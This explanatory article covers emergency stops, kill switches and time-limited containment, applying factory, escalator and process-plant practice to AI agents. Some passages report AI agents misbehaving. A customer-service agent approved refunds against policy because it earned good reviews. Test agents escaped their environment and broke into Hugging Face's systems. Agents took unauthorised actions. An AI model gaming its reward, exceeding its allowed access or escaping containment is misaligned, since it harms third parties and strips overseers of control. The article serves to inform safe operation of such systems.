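# Emergency kill switches and time-limited containment for runaway automated systems

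## What an emergency stop does and what makes one good

An emergency stop is any function that halts a running system to prevent or limit harm, whether a person or a device triggers it. The most familiar form is the red button beside a factory machine or an escalator. Chemical plants have automatic shutdown systems, stock exchanges suspend trading when prices fall too far, and trading firms have software that can cancel all their orders at once. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives an early legal example, an 1893 act in which the US Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control the train's speed.

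AI agents are the newest candidates for an emergency stop. These programs connect an AI model to software that lets it send messages, change records and move money. On 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which agents took unauthorised actions, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on running them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, organisations should be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its network access and its link to the model.

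### A refund agent goes wrong

Suppose an online shop lets an AI customer-service agent issue refunds, and the agent begins to approve refunds that the shop's policy forbids. This example is invented, but the trade publication TechTarget lists the same fault among those a firm should be ready to halt. *Riscurile tăcute ale inteligenței artificiale*, a Știrile ProTV news item from Romania based on CNBC's reporting, describes a real case in which IBM found a customer-service agent that had started approving refunds against policy because doing so brought it good reviews. The same item describes a drinks manufacturer whose AI system failed to recognise new holiday labels, treated them as an error and kept ordering more production, leaving the company with hundreds of thousands of surplus cans.

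Each of these is a *runaway system*, meaning an automated system that keeps acting harmfully faster than its normal supervision can correct it. The system doesn't have to be intelligent or have bad intent. If the shop's supervisor reads a sample of conversations every afternoon, that will catch a rude reply but come too late to stop a system that issues 40 wrong refunds a minute.

One way the shop can intervene is with a *kill switch*, an emergency stop for software that cancels pending actions and blocks new ones. Here it would withdraw the refunds that have not yet gone out and revoke the digital credentials the agent uses to reach the payment system. TechTarget uses the term more loosely, for anything from pausing one conversation to ending every connection. It says the switch must sit outside the model's own reasoning, where the agent cannot ignore or disable it.

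A *circuit breaker* halts the system automatically when a measured quantity crosses a preset limit, such as £12,000 of refunds within an hour. *Containment* is the broadest of these terms and covers all measures that limit what a system can do or reach, from slowing it down to shutting it off completely. Examples include capping refunds at five a minute and cutting the agent's network connection.

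After any of these measures, the shop wants the agent in a *safe state*, meaning that it does no further harm once stopped. Turning the agent off does not always achieve this. If the shop shuts it down halfway through a transaction, the books may show a refund that the customer never received, and other customers with questions will get no reply in the chat. The shop would do better to block refunds, complete or reverse the half-finished transactions, and pass the conversations to human staff.

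How the halt ends is a separate choice. A *latched stop* lasts until someone deliberately resets it, as on factory machines. A *self-expiring halt* ends at a set time unless someone renews it, as on stock exchanges. The shop could lock refunds until a manager restores them, or suspend them for 30 minutes and let them resume unless someone extends the suspension.

Suppose the refunds were legitimate because the shop had recalled a faulty kettle overnight, and nobody had told the people watching the refund totals. Then the halt was a *false stop*, a stop that no danger justified, which engineers call a spurious trip. To tell false stops from real ones later, the shop needs a *reason code*, a standard label for the cause, recorded when the stop begins, such as "refund total over limit" or "manual, suspected fraud". TechTarget also recommends logging which switch fired, when and why. The shop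 then uses this record in a *post-stabilisation review*, which examines, once the danger is contained, whether the stop was justified, whether it worked and on what terms operation may resume.

### Containment time

*Containment time* runs from the first harmful action to the last. It has four parts: detecting the fault, deciding to stop, executing the stop, and clearing the actions already under way. Damage is roughly the harm rate multiplied by that time:

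damage ≈ harm rate × (detection + decision + execution + clearing)

The refund agent pays out 40 wrong £50 refunds a minute, a harm rate of £2,000 a minute. After six minutes, its refunds reach the £12,000 limit and an alarm sounds. If the alarm only notifies a manager, staff take ten minutes to decide and four to carry out the stop. If the alarm triggers a circuit breaker, refunds stop half a minute later. For now, this example counts clearing as zero.

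| | Staff decide | Automatic pause |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Decision and execution | 14 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| Containment time | 20 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| Loss at £2,000 a minute | £40,000 | £13,000 |

The multiplication gives only a rough estimate because harm rates seldom hold steady. If customers start telling their friends about the refunds, the last minutes cost more than the first, and cutting them saves more than the table suggests. The shop can also lower the harm rate. With the cap of five refunds a minute already in place, the rate would be £250 a minute, an eighth of what it was. The loss would fall by less, from £40,000 to £15,500, because the refunds would take 48 minutes to reach the £12,000 limit and set off the alarm, and staff would still need 14 minutes to decide and act. Lowering the alarm limit to £1,500 as well would bring detection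 back to six minutes and the loss down to £5,000, at the risk of more false alarms. The cap would also make honest customers wait on a busy day.

Detecting a failure can be harder than it seems, because a wrong refund looks much like a right one and the customer has no reason to complain. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* describes a survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders, commissioned by the communications vendor Sinch, in which 74% said they had shut down or rolled back a customer-communications agent over governance failures. Among firms that reported fully mature guardrails, the share was 81%. Sinch attributes the difference to better-equipped firms seeing failures sooner. That may be right, but the figures would look the same if those firms ran more agents.

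The time people take to decide to press a stop button can outweigh every other delay, even when the button is in plain sight. Before dawn on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The equipment was the same both times, but two incidents are not enough to prove that the campaign made the difference. Trained people hesitate too. According to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites, only about 3% of unstable aircraft approaches end in the go-around that the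 rules require. In Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, a vice president at the security firm Checkmarx says that someone must be able to stop an AI agent "without a meeting".

Software should carry out a stop in fractions of a second, and TechTarget advises pushing the stop signal to the agent instead of waiting for the agent to check in. The network carrying the signal can still fail, so it helps if the agent switches to a locked or limited mode whenever it loses contact with its controls. The shop might spend its four minutes on something more mundane, such as finding out which accounts the agent uses.

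That leaves clearing, which the table set at zero. Suppose that 120 approved refunds are waiting at the bank when the agent halts. Unless the kill switch cancels them, they take another three minutes to pay out and add £6,000. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* notes that stopping a payment agent may not cancel an instruction it has already sent, so the business has to find out whether each payment is pending, completed or still possible to stop. A dashboard that shows no activity is therefore poor evidence that the trouble is over. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stand-down drill, in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and then checks that they are inactive and can no longer reach any system. The drill should include agents working together, because tests of one agent at a time can miss what a group can do.

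### When a stop is worth its cost

The automatic pause saves £27,000 when the refunds are wrong. It also has a cost, and the shop pays that cost whether the refunds are wrong or not. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm the stop would avert if it is, and C the cost of the stop. Letting the agent run carries an expected avoidable loss of p × H, while stopping costs C. So the shop should stop when

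p × H > C, or equivalently p > C / H.

If a 30-minute pause costs £9,000 in staff time and lost custom, and would prevent £27,000 of harm (H) if the danger is real, it is worth making whenever the probability of real danger is above one third. H counts only harm that the stop can still prevent, so it excludes the £13,000 lost before the pause takes effect.

A manager who stops a system when the chance that it needs stopping is exactly one third will be wrong two times in three and still break even, so a run of false stops does not prove that someone has set the limit badly.

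The probability is harder to estimate than the costs. Suppose the agent fails in one hour out of 1,000, and the alarm sounds in 95% of those hours but also in 1% of ordinary ones, when there is a recall or a post-holiday rush. Because ordinary hours are much more common, an alarm means real trouble only about 9% of the time. That is far below the threshold of one third, so pausing the whole agent on the alarm alone would lose money on average. If the shop can instead pause only refunds and leave the agent answering questions, and this reduces the cost to £1,800, the threshold falls to one fifteenth, or just under 7%, and the same weak alarm justifies a pause. This is the best argument for the layered design that TechTarget recommends, with narrow automatic stops for doubtful signals and a global hard stop as the last resort.

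The rule works tolerably for refunds. It has three gaps that matter a good deal elsewhere.

The C / H threshold measures reversible and irreversible harm on the same scale. The shop may recover some of its money. Perez describes an investment agent that sells a client's holdings faster than the client can read the confirmations, and unwinding a completed trade is slow, costly and incomplete. When a loss would be permanent, there is good reason to stop at a probability lower than C / H, since the operator can still correct a mistaken pause.

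Stopping a system can cause harm. An escalator that halts abruptly can throw its riders, and a chemical plant that loses power mid-reaction can release the gas its operators meant to contain. One could count such harm in C, but C would then depend on how the operator stops the system, which a single yes-or-no comparison leaves out.

The third gap is that the losses can fall on someone other than the operator. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and Perez writes that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. An operator that counts only its own losses will set H too low in such a case and let the system run too long. The victim can block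 access to its own systems but has no way to halt the agents at their source, or even to know whom to contact. The NCSC's August advice, as reported by Professional Security, addresses part of this problem by saying that organisations should make it easy for third parties to identify whose agent they are dealing with.

### The questions every stop regime must answer

This kind of arithmetic assumes that somebody can stop the system and is entitled to. Perez argues that a stop is more an institutional practice than a device, and sets out four questions that any regime for stopping must settle.

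1. What stop is technically possible, at which point in the system, how fast, and with what side effects?
2. Who may stop what, and over whose objection?
3. What evidence justifies a stop?
4. Whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting one?

A system can easily have one of the first two without the other. In one of Perez's scenarios, an AI agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child, who has no account on the system and finds no mechanical switch. To look for this gap in practice, Perez had two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but absent, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical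 harms and AI agents. Both findings are approximate, because a database of harms will tend to leave out stops that came early enough to prevent any harm, and because whether a stop "was possible" is a judgement about something that did not happen.

The shop's limit of £12,000 an hour answers the third question. As for the fourth, a customer who writes in to ask why she has received £50 has information that is not in the refund total, and it matters whether the clerk who reads her message may act on it or must first persuade an engineer. A firm can settle some of this before the agent handles its first request. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC wants teams to work out before deployment who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it.

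Two more questions should be added to Perez's four: how long the stop lasts and who reviews it. If a shop locks refunds and names nobody to unlock them, valid refunds stay blocked. If a halt lapses after 30 minutes and the fault remains, losses resume at £2,000 a minute. Lawmakers have given these questions little attention. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in seven. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve during it, or when operation may resume.

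## Emergency stops on machines

Engineers agreed long ago on who may stop a factory machine and how long the stop lasts. Most of these rules are in ISO 13850, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that dates from 1996. The second edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), added the requirements that a person reset the stop by hand and that the button latch mechanically, so that it stays in once pushed. The third edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), was still current in April 2026, though ISO had begun a periodic review of it in October 2025.

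### From the button to the restart

ISO counts a function as an emergency stop only if a single human action starts it. A light curtain that halts a press when a hand breaks its beam does not meet this definition, because nobody has to decide to stop the press.

A worker sees a colleague's sleeve drifting towards the spinning cutter of a metal-cutting milling machine and hits the red emergency stop button. One push must be enough to stop the machine in any operating mode. It must override every other function except protective ones, such as fire suppression or a mechanism that releases a trapped person.

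The stop then holds until someone resets it, and no start command may take effect before then, whether from a second control panel or from a program waiting for the next part. A person resets the stop by releasing the latched button, usually by twisting or pulling it. The release must not set the cutter turning, so someone has to give a separate start command. This protects a worker who is still freeing his sleeve when a colleague twists the button out. The maker's instructions must tell operators to inspect the machine before they reset it. If several buttons are latched, the machine must stay off until someone has released them all, according to *E-Stop*, a guide from the industrial sensor manufacturer Leuze.

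A factory can usually afford a stop with no time limit, because an idle milling machine costs production and harms nobody.

ISO also requires emergency stops to be designed so that the decision to press one "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". Under the rule that a stop is worthwhile when p > C / H, designers must in effect make C, the loss from stopping, small. They weigh the side effects beforehand, using a risk assessment, so that a worker with only a second to decide can act on a slight suspicion.

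The button is a back-up. ISO forbids manufacturers from using it as a substitute for guards, and Leuze ranks it below safer design and technical safeguards because it works only if a person acts. A latched stop also does not protect a maintenance worker inside the machine, because anyone passing can release the button. ISO states that it does not count as a measure against unexpected start-up.

### What happens to the power

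IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories. A milling cutter might coast for 40 seconds without power, but stop in three seconds if its motor brakes it.

| Category | Power | Effect on the milling machine | Allowed as an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off at once | Cutter coasts for 40 seconds; the head may drop if it has no brake | Yes |
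| 1 | On until standstill, then off | Motor brakes the cutter in 3 seconds, then loses power | Yes |
| 2 | On throughout | Motor brakes the cutter in 3 seconds; another motor holds the head in place | No |

Category 2 is useful for ordinary pauses, such as when an operator wants to measure the workpiece without losing the head's position. Its weakness in an emergency is that it relies on the control electronics to keep the machine still. The motors still have power, so a fault or a stray command could turn the cutter while somebody's hand is beside it. Categories 0 and 1 leave the motors without the energy to move anything. Leuze points out that the electronics that control a motor may stay live, provided that the movement has safely stopped.

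Designers use a risk assessment to choose between the two permitted categories. Category 0 needs the least equipment and works even when the motor's controller has failed, so it suits machines that friction stops quickly. On the milling machine, it would leave the cutter spinning 37 seconds longer than category 1. But category 1 relies on the controller to brake the motor, and the controller may be the part that has failed. Designers therefore commonly add a timer that cuts the power whether or not the braking has worked.

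Cutting the power does not by itself make a machine safe. Leuze distinguishes the emergency stop, which ends a dangerous movement, from "E-Off", which ends a flow of energy, and gives the example of a vertical axis without a brake that sinks under gravity after its compressed air is shut off. ISO mentions magnetic chucks, which grip a workpiece and may have to keep working after the stop. If the chuck let go while the workpiece was still spinning, the workpiece would fly across the workshop, so the safe state for such a machine is with the motor off and the magnet on. Some machines also need to be shut down in a set order, as is normal in process plants.

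### How far one button reaches

A stop button's *span of control* is the part of the machinery it halts. By default this is the whole machine, but ISO allows a smaller span where stopping all the linked machinery could create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. For example, if a milling machine shares a conveyor with a hardening oven, halting the conveyor might leave parts to overheat, so the designer might limit the mill's button to the mill.

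ISO tells designers to set the boundaries of each span by considering what a person can see from the button, whether people nearby could recognise a danger by sight, noise or smell, who is exposed, and what hazards are adjacent. Spans may overlap, but each must be recognisable at the button itself, preferably from its position or a pictogram, because a frightened person should not have to read text. Leuze complains that the standard does not make clear what the marking should look like. This could delay the response to an emergency, because a worker who pushes the nearest button and stops the wrong machine has to look for another button.

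Walking to a stop button adds to the delay. ISO 13850 gives no precise spacing, but Leuze cites a packaging machine standard that limits the walk to 5 metres. A draft standard for conveyors allowed up to 20 metres on long straight lines, which takes about 14 seconds to walk at an ordinary pace. Makers can avoid most of the walk by running a pull cord along the conveyor to stop it.

ISO does not require an emergency stop on hand-held or hand-operated machines, or on any machine where one would not reduce the risk. A power drill already stops when its user lets go of the trigger, and finding a separate stop button would take longer. On other machines, the button may not stop the moving part any sooner. It could even do harm there, because someone might spend time pressing it instead of getting clear.

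### The European rules

ISO standards are voluntary, but in the European Union the Machinery Directive (2006/42/EC) makes emergency stops a legal duty. Its section on them closely resembles ISO 13850 and requires visible, quickly accessible devices that halt the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating additional risks. The stop command must persist until someone deliberately releases the device, and releasing it must only permit a restart, not trigger one. The directive exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not help, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not make possible the special measures that the danger requires.

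Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 is due to replace the directive on 20 January 2027. It keeps the emergency stop and adds rules for autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless tractors, which works without constant operator involvement. Where relevant, these machines must have a supervisory function that lets a person remotely receive information and stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor may give these commands only when they can see the working area, directly or by camera, and the machine must not operate when the function is inactive.

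Unlike a worker at a mill, who can see a caught sleeve, a remote supervisor depends on sensors and alerts. A machine that fails to detect a child in the field may therefore also fail to warn the one person able to stop it. The regulation requires that the supervisor's information give a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, which is difficult to achieve. It also requires machines with control systems whose behaviour evolves after delivery to stay within their defined task and movement space. Makers must provide for recording data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems and keeping it for a year. The EU AI Act separately mentions a "stop" button for high-risk AI systems.

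### The stop nobody pressed

Factory workers can learn in training where the emergency stop buttons are, but escalators have much the same device for use by people with no training.

Steven McCluskey, a 40-year-old carpenter, died after an escalator accident at Davis station. Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026), which draws on reporting by NBC Boston and the Boston Globe, describes surveillance video in which more than a dozen people passed him in 22 minutes. The escalator had a red button at the top and another at the bottom. An inspector from the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) had started work at 4:45 and was working through the station's opening tasks when McCluskey fell at about 5:00. An employee stopped the escalator at 5:21.

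Accounts conflict over the first call for help. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that a passer-by called 911 after roughly 18 minutes and that this call brought MBTA staff to the scene. According to Infobae, nobody had contacted the emergency services when the employee arrived.

No rider pressed the button. Indifference fits most of what the video shows, but not the two people who briefly pulled at McCluskey before moving on, since they had noticed he was in trouble and tried to help. Perez cites a study of security footage from several countries in which at least one bystander intervened in nine of ten public conflicts, so a complete absence of help would have been unusual. He also notes that riders were passing on the parallel staircase, and some of them may never have come within reach of a button. Even when a button is designed so that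 people do not have to weigh the consequences of pressing it, they still have to remember that it is there.

Public advice issued since the accident is meant to supply that knowledge. In June, the neighbouring City of Cambridge published *Escalator Safety* (2026), which tells riders to notice where the buttons are as they approach, press one in an emergency and call 911. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that in the July accident on the same escalator, the person just ahead of the trapped rider pressed the button, and the rider was left with a hand injury. The rider had just reached the bottom, where one of the buttons is, so the quick stop may be explained just as well by the button being close as by any publicity.

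After the first accident, MBTA staff checked the escalator, found no technical fault and returned it to service. Inspection before restart is sound practice, but it covers only the machine, and the delay came from the people around it. Two earlier deaths on the same network, in 2005 and 2009, had also involved clothing caught in an escalator. Robert Cotton, an escalator consultant quoted by Infobae, says the MBTA failed in its duty as a public carrier. If he is right, the operator still has to watch its escalators even though any rider can stop them.

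### The stop nobody needed

A false emergency stop can also be dangerous, because it is abrupt and can pitch escalator riders forward. Ordinary halts can use a gentler "glide stop", which in the Washington system that Perez describes brought the steps to rest within 60 inches, or about a metre and a half. But a glide stop is too slow when a scarf is trapped. At a typical speed of half a metre a second, an even slowdown over that distance takes about six seconds, and the steps would keep pulling at the scarf the whole time.

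Washington's transit authority once left the emergency stop buttons on its escalators unpublicised because officials feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. London's railway byelaws let anyone stop an escalator in an emergency, but threaten a fine for activating an emergency system "without reasonable cause".

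A rough calculation suggests that Washington's first policy was a poor trade-off. Assume that one needless stop in 1,000 causes a serious fall, and that a death is ten times as bad as such a fall. Each needless stop then does one ten-thousandth as much harm as a death, so signs that save one life are worth having even if they lead to 9,999 extra pranks. Both figures are guesses, and stops would be more harmful on an escalator crowded with frail passengers. But even if stops were a hundred times as harmful, saving one life would still outweigh 99 extra pranks.

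Fines deter only people who expect to be caught, and when anyone can press a stop button, it is hard to find out who did. In *Holzhauer v. Saks & Co.* (1997), a Maryland court refused to infer from an escalator accident alone that the operator had been negligent. Perez cites the case to show that when everyone present can stop a machine, it may be impossible to establish who was responsible. An injured rider may then have no one to hold liable, and the operator may never learn whether the stop was a prank, a mistake or a sensible response to something only one person saw.

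A locked or staff-only button would make stops easier to trace, but would delay them while someone found an employee. Open access works well on an escalator because the danger is easy to see, ordinary riders know enough to judge it, and a mistaken stop seldom does lasting harm. The case for letting anyone press the button is much weaker where stopping is itself dangerous.

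## Emergency shutdown in process plants

Process plants, such as oil refineries, chemical works and offshore gas platforms, make or refine material in bulk. Operators cannot simply switch them off because, as Perez explains, the running equipment keeps heat, pressure and reactive chemicals under control.

In one type of reactor, two chemicals combine and give off heat. A pump feeds in one of them, a stirrer mixes them, and cold water in a jacket around the vessel carries the heat away. Cutting the power stops the feed, but it also stops the stirrer and the cooling water. The chemicals already in the vessel keep reacting. As they get hotter they react faster, which makes them hotter still, until the vessel bursts or vents its contents.

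The operators should instead close the feed first and keep the stirrer and the cooling water running, perhaps for hours. If the temperature still climbs, they can inject a substance that halts the reaction. They cut the power only once the vessel is cool. A category 1 stop on a machine also keeps the power on until the motion ends, but a plant may have dozens of pumps and valves to stop in the right order. Even in an imminent danger, a US federal court that halts an operation may not send away the people needed to bring it down "in a safe and orderly manner".

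Plants have several layers of protection. If the cooling fails, an alarm alerts the operator, who may be able to fix the problem. If that doesn't work, an automatic system shuts the reactor down. As further backup, relief valves let pressure out before the vessel bursts, and walls or basins contain spills. The alarm helps only if the operator interprets it correctly. According to Perez, control-room staff at DuPont's La Porte plant in Texas received several high-pressure alarms in 2014 and blamed a familiar problem with liquid collecting in the vent pipes. The cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

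### The safety instrumented system

Engineers call the automatic layer a *safety instrumented system*. It consists of sensors, a logic unit and devices that act on the process, usually valves. On the reactor, a sensor measures the temperature, a small dedicated computer compares it with a limit of 110°C, and a valve in the feed line closes if the temperature exceeds that limit.

The plant's ordinary control system adjusts the cooling water to hold the reactor at 90°C. The safety system has its own sensor, computer and valve because a fault in the control system may have caused the danger. If the two systems shared a sensor and it stuck at 90°C, the controller would not increase the cooling water as the reactor overheated, and the safety system would never trip.

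In most plants, losing power or signal also triggers the shutdown. Compressed air holds the feed valve open against a spring, so the valve closes if the air supply fails. Perez describes this as the dominant industry practice and not a requirement of the standard. The drawback is that a blown fuse can stop a plant that is running normally.

Two international standards set out how to design these systems. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in any industry and matters most to the firms that make the components. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. Its second edition dates from 2016, and the United States adopted it as a national standard in 2018. Under IEC 61511, a plant trip is normally latched, like a factory emergency stop. The plant must stay in its safe state until someone resets the system, unless the designers have specified otherwise.

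The designers also need to know the *process safety time*, which runs from the initial failure to the accident that would follow if no safety system acted. Suppose the vessel would burst ten minutes after the reactor's cooling pump fails. The temperature takes six minutes to reach 110°C. The sensor and computer then need five seconds, and the valve takes 25 seconds to close. The chemicals already inside keep heating up for another two minutes. The total is eight and a half minutes, which leaves a margin of 90 seconds.

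An operator could not do this job reliably. A common rule of thumb allows at least ten minutes for a person to notice an alarm, work out what it means and act, but only four minutes remain when the temperature reaches the limit. A limit of 100°C would give more time but cause more false stops. Each extra minute of delay with the refund agent cost another £2,000, whereas at the reactor the first nine minutes do very little damage and the vessel is destroyed in the tenth.

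### How often the system may fail

A safety system spends nearly all its life waiting, so a valve can rust in place for months before anyone finds out. The standards therefore grade each safety function by its average *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it will not work when the plant needs it. The grades are called *safety integrity levels*, or SILs. For functions needed no more than about once a year, they are:

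| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Fails about once in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 demands |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 demands |

Suppose the feed valve develops a dangerous undetected failure at a rate of 0.01 a year. "Dangerous" means that the fault would stop the valve from closing, and "undetected" means that only a test would reveal it. Engineers test the valve once a year and repair any fault they find. Just after a test, the chance that the valve has failed is close to zero. Just before the next one, it is close to 0.01. On average over the year it is half that:

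average probability of failure on demand ≈ failure rate × test interval / 2 = 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005

The valve will therefore fail to close about once in 200 demands, which puts it in the SIL 2 band. If the cooling fails once every ten years and the rest of the safety system always works, the vessel will burst about once in 2,000 years.

The sensor and the computer can also fail, and their probabilities of failure add to the valve's. If the sensor's is also 0.005 and the computer's is 0.0005, the total is about 0.0105, which puts the whole function in SIL 1. Testing everything twice a year would halve that and bring it back to SIL 2. The formula assumes that each test finds every fault, which is optimistic if the engineers only check that the valve starts to move.

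These figures cover only parts that wear out or break at random. If a programmer types in a limit of 1,100°C instead of 110°C, the system will fail on every demand, however good its valve is. The standards deal with such mistakes through rules on design, checking and testing, because nobody can give a believable failure rate for them.

### Voting between sensors

A single sensor can miss a real danger or cause a false stop. Adding sensors helps, but how much depends on how many must agree before the plant shuts down. Under *one-out-of-two* voting, either of two sensors can shut down the plant; under *two-out-of-two*, both must agree; and under *two-out-of-three*, any two of the three must agree.

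Suppose each sensor misses 1% of real dangers and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary occasions, and that the sensors fail independently. One-out-of-two voting misses a danger only if both sensors miss it, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. It trips falsely if either sensor is wrong, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99%. Two-out-of-two reverses these figures. Under two-out-of-three, an error of either kind needs at least two wrong sensors:

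3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0298%

| Voting | Missed dangers | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| One-out-of-two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two-out-of-two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.0298% | 0.0298% |

With two sensors, the designer can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Adding a third sensor and requiring two to agree makes both kinds about 34 times rarer than with a single sensor. One-out-of-two voting still misses the fewest dangers, but that is rarely worth the extra false stops. If one occasion in 1,000 is a real danger, one-out-of-two is better than two-out-of-three only when a missed danger does more than about 99,000 times as much harm as a false stop. A third sensor also lets engineers take one out for testing while the other two keep working.

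The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that sensors fail independently. Three sensors on the same pipe can all clog with the same sludge, freeze on the same night or carry the same calibration error. Engineers call this *common-cause failure*. A simple way to allow for it is to assume that some fraction of failures, often between 1% and 10%, affects all the sensors at once.

At 10%, one-tenth of each sensor's 1% miss rate is shared, so all three sensors miss the same danger 0.1% of the time. Two-out-of-three voting then misses about 0.12% of dangers, four times as many as before. One-out-of-two misses about 0.11%, so it loses most of its advantage. Adding a fourth or fifth identical sensor could not bring the figure below 0.1%. It would help more to fit a sensor that works on a different principle, connect it at a different point and have a different technician calibrate it.

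### Who may order a shutdown

Automatic systems cover only the dangers that their designers foresaw. Other dangers need a human decision, and US rules require plants to settle in advance who will make it. OSHA (1992), the federal workplace safety regulator, issued its process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, to prevent catastrophic releases of hazardous chemicals. The rule requires written procedures that state when an emergency shutdown is required and assign responsibility for it to qualified operators, so that it happens "in a safe and timely manner". The Environmental Protection Agency's parallel rule, *Operating procedures*, has nearly the same wording on shutdown.

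Reserving shutdown for qualified operators can exclude a worker who smells a leak. According to Perez, federal rules give such a worker only the right to refuse work that he reasonably believes could kill or seriously injure him. California went further after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Since October 2017, any refinery employee in the state may recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a process hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit, who knows the shutdown sequence, may order one.

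### Piper Alpha

The Piper Alpha disaster shows how much can depend on whether people feel free to use such a power. Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, operated by Occidental Petroleum. On the night of 6 July 1988, a leak caused an explosion and a series of fires, killing 167 men.

The first explosion came at about 22:00, and the control-room operator triggered the emergency shutdown before he escaped. But Piper Alpha shared an oil pipeline to shore with two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan, and both kept pumping. Drawing on Lord Cullen's public inquiry, Macleod and Richardson (2018) explain in *Piper Alpha* that the shutdown valve on the platform's own oil line appears not to have closed tightly, so oil from the other platforms flowed backwards through it and fed the fire. The burning oil heated the high-pressure gas lines. The gas line from Tartan burst at about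 22:20, and two more burst over the next hour. Tartan began shutting down its oil production only at about 22:40, and Claymore at about 23:00.

Macleod and Richardson judge that stopping the oil sooner would probably have made a difference. Stopping the gas almost certainly would not have helped, because the long pipelines between the platforms held far more gas than the crews could release in time.

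Accounts differ on why the other platforms kept producing. Chemical Processing's *Piper Alpha Disaster*, a trade podcast, attributes this to a lack of authority to stop. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* describes crews who "did not feel empowered" to stop without instructions from shore. The second explanation is more convincing, because British law had required a registered manager in charge of every offshore installation since 1971, and other accounts describe the two managers as choosing to wait for orders from Aberdeen. A manager with the power to stop can still hesitate when a mistaken shutdown would lose his company a night's production.

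Even a decisive manager might have acted too late. The managers reportedly learned of the explosion only shortly before 22:20, because it had knocked out Piper Alpha's communications, and Macleod and Richardson consider the platform doomed once the first gas line burst. A faster shutdown would have required automation, such as a trip that stopped Tartan and Claymore whenever they lost contact with Piper Alpha. Such a trip would also have halted both platforms every time a communications link failed.

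Cullen made 106 recommendations. According to Hansard (1990), the record of the British parliament, the government accepted his main proposal, which requires each operator to submit a *safety case*, a detailed demonstration that it can control its major hazards and get people off safely. A new installation may not start work until the regulator has accepted its safety case. The government had already introduced regulations on emergency shutdown valves.

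### Switching off the protection

Engineers sometimes have to disable, or *bypass*, a safety function to test or repair it while the plant runs, and during that time it gives no protection. A function with an average failure probability of 0.005 is already unavailable for the equivalent of 44 hours a year. If engineers bypass it for another 44 hours, for example because they forget to restore it after a test, they double the chance that it will be unavailable when the plant needs it.

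IEC 61511 allows a plant to keep running with a safety device bypassed only if a hazard analysis has shown that other measures reduce the risk enough. For example, a worker might watch a separate temperature gauge and stand ready to close the feed by hand. Many plants also set a time limit, often the end of the shift, after which someone more senior must approve an extension. Like latching the stop, this limit makes protection the default when nobody acts. If the safety function re-arms automatically when the limit expires, an unfinished repair can trip the plant, so it is wise to sound a warning first.

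On Piper Alpha, the crew in effect bypassed the fire pumps' automatic start without a time limit. They switched the pumps to manual when divers were in the water, so that the intakes would not suck a diver in. As Macleod and Richardson recount, diving was so routine that the pumps stayed on manual most of the time. Other platforms used an override only while divers were working close to the intakes. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reports that Piper Alpha's practice continued despite a recommendation to change it. When the fire came, smoke and flames kept men from reaching the pumps to start them by hand. Automatic pumps might not have saved the platform, since scale had blocked many of the spray heads, but water could have cooled the gas lines and gained time.

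### Finding the cause before restarting

A plant trip usually sets off many alarms. If a reactor's cooling pump fails, for example, the water flow drops, the temperature and pressure rise, the feed valve closes and the feed flow falls to zero. Within minutes, the operator may see a dozen warnings, most of them caused by the shutdown itself. A *first-out alarm* marks which warning came first and holds that record until someone clears it. This record serves as an automatic reason code for the trip.

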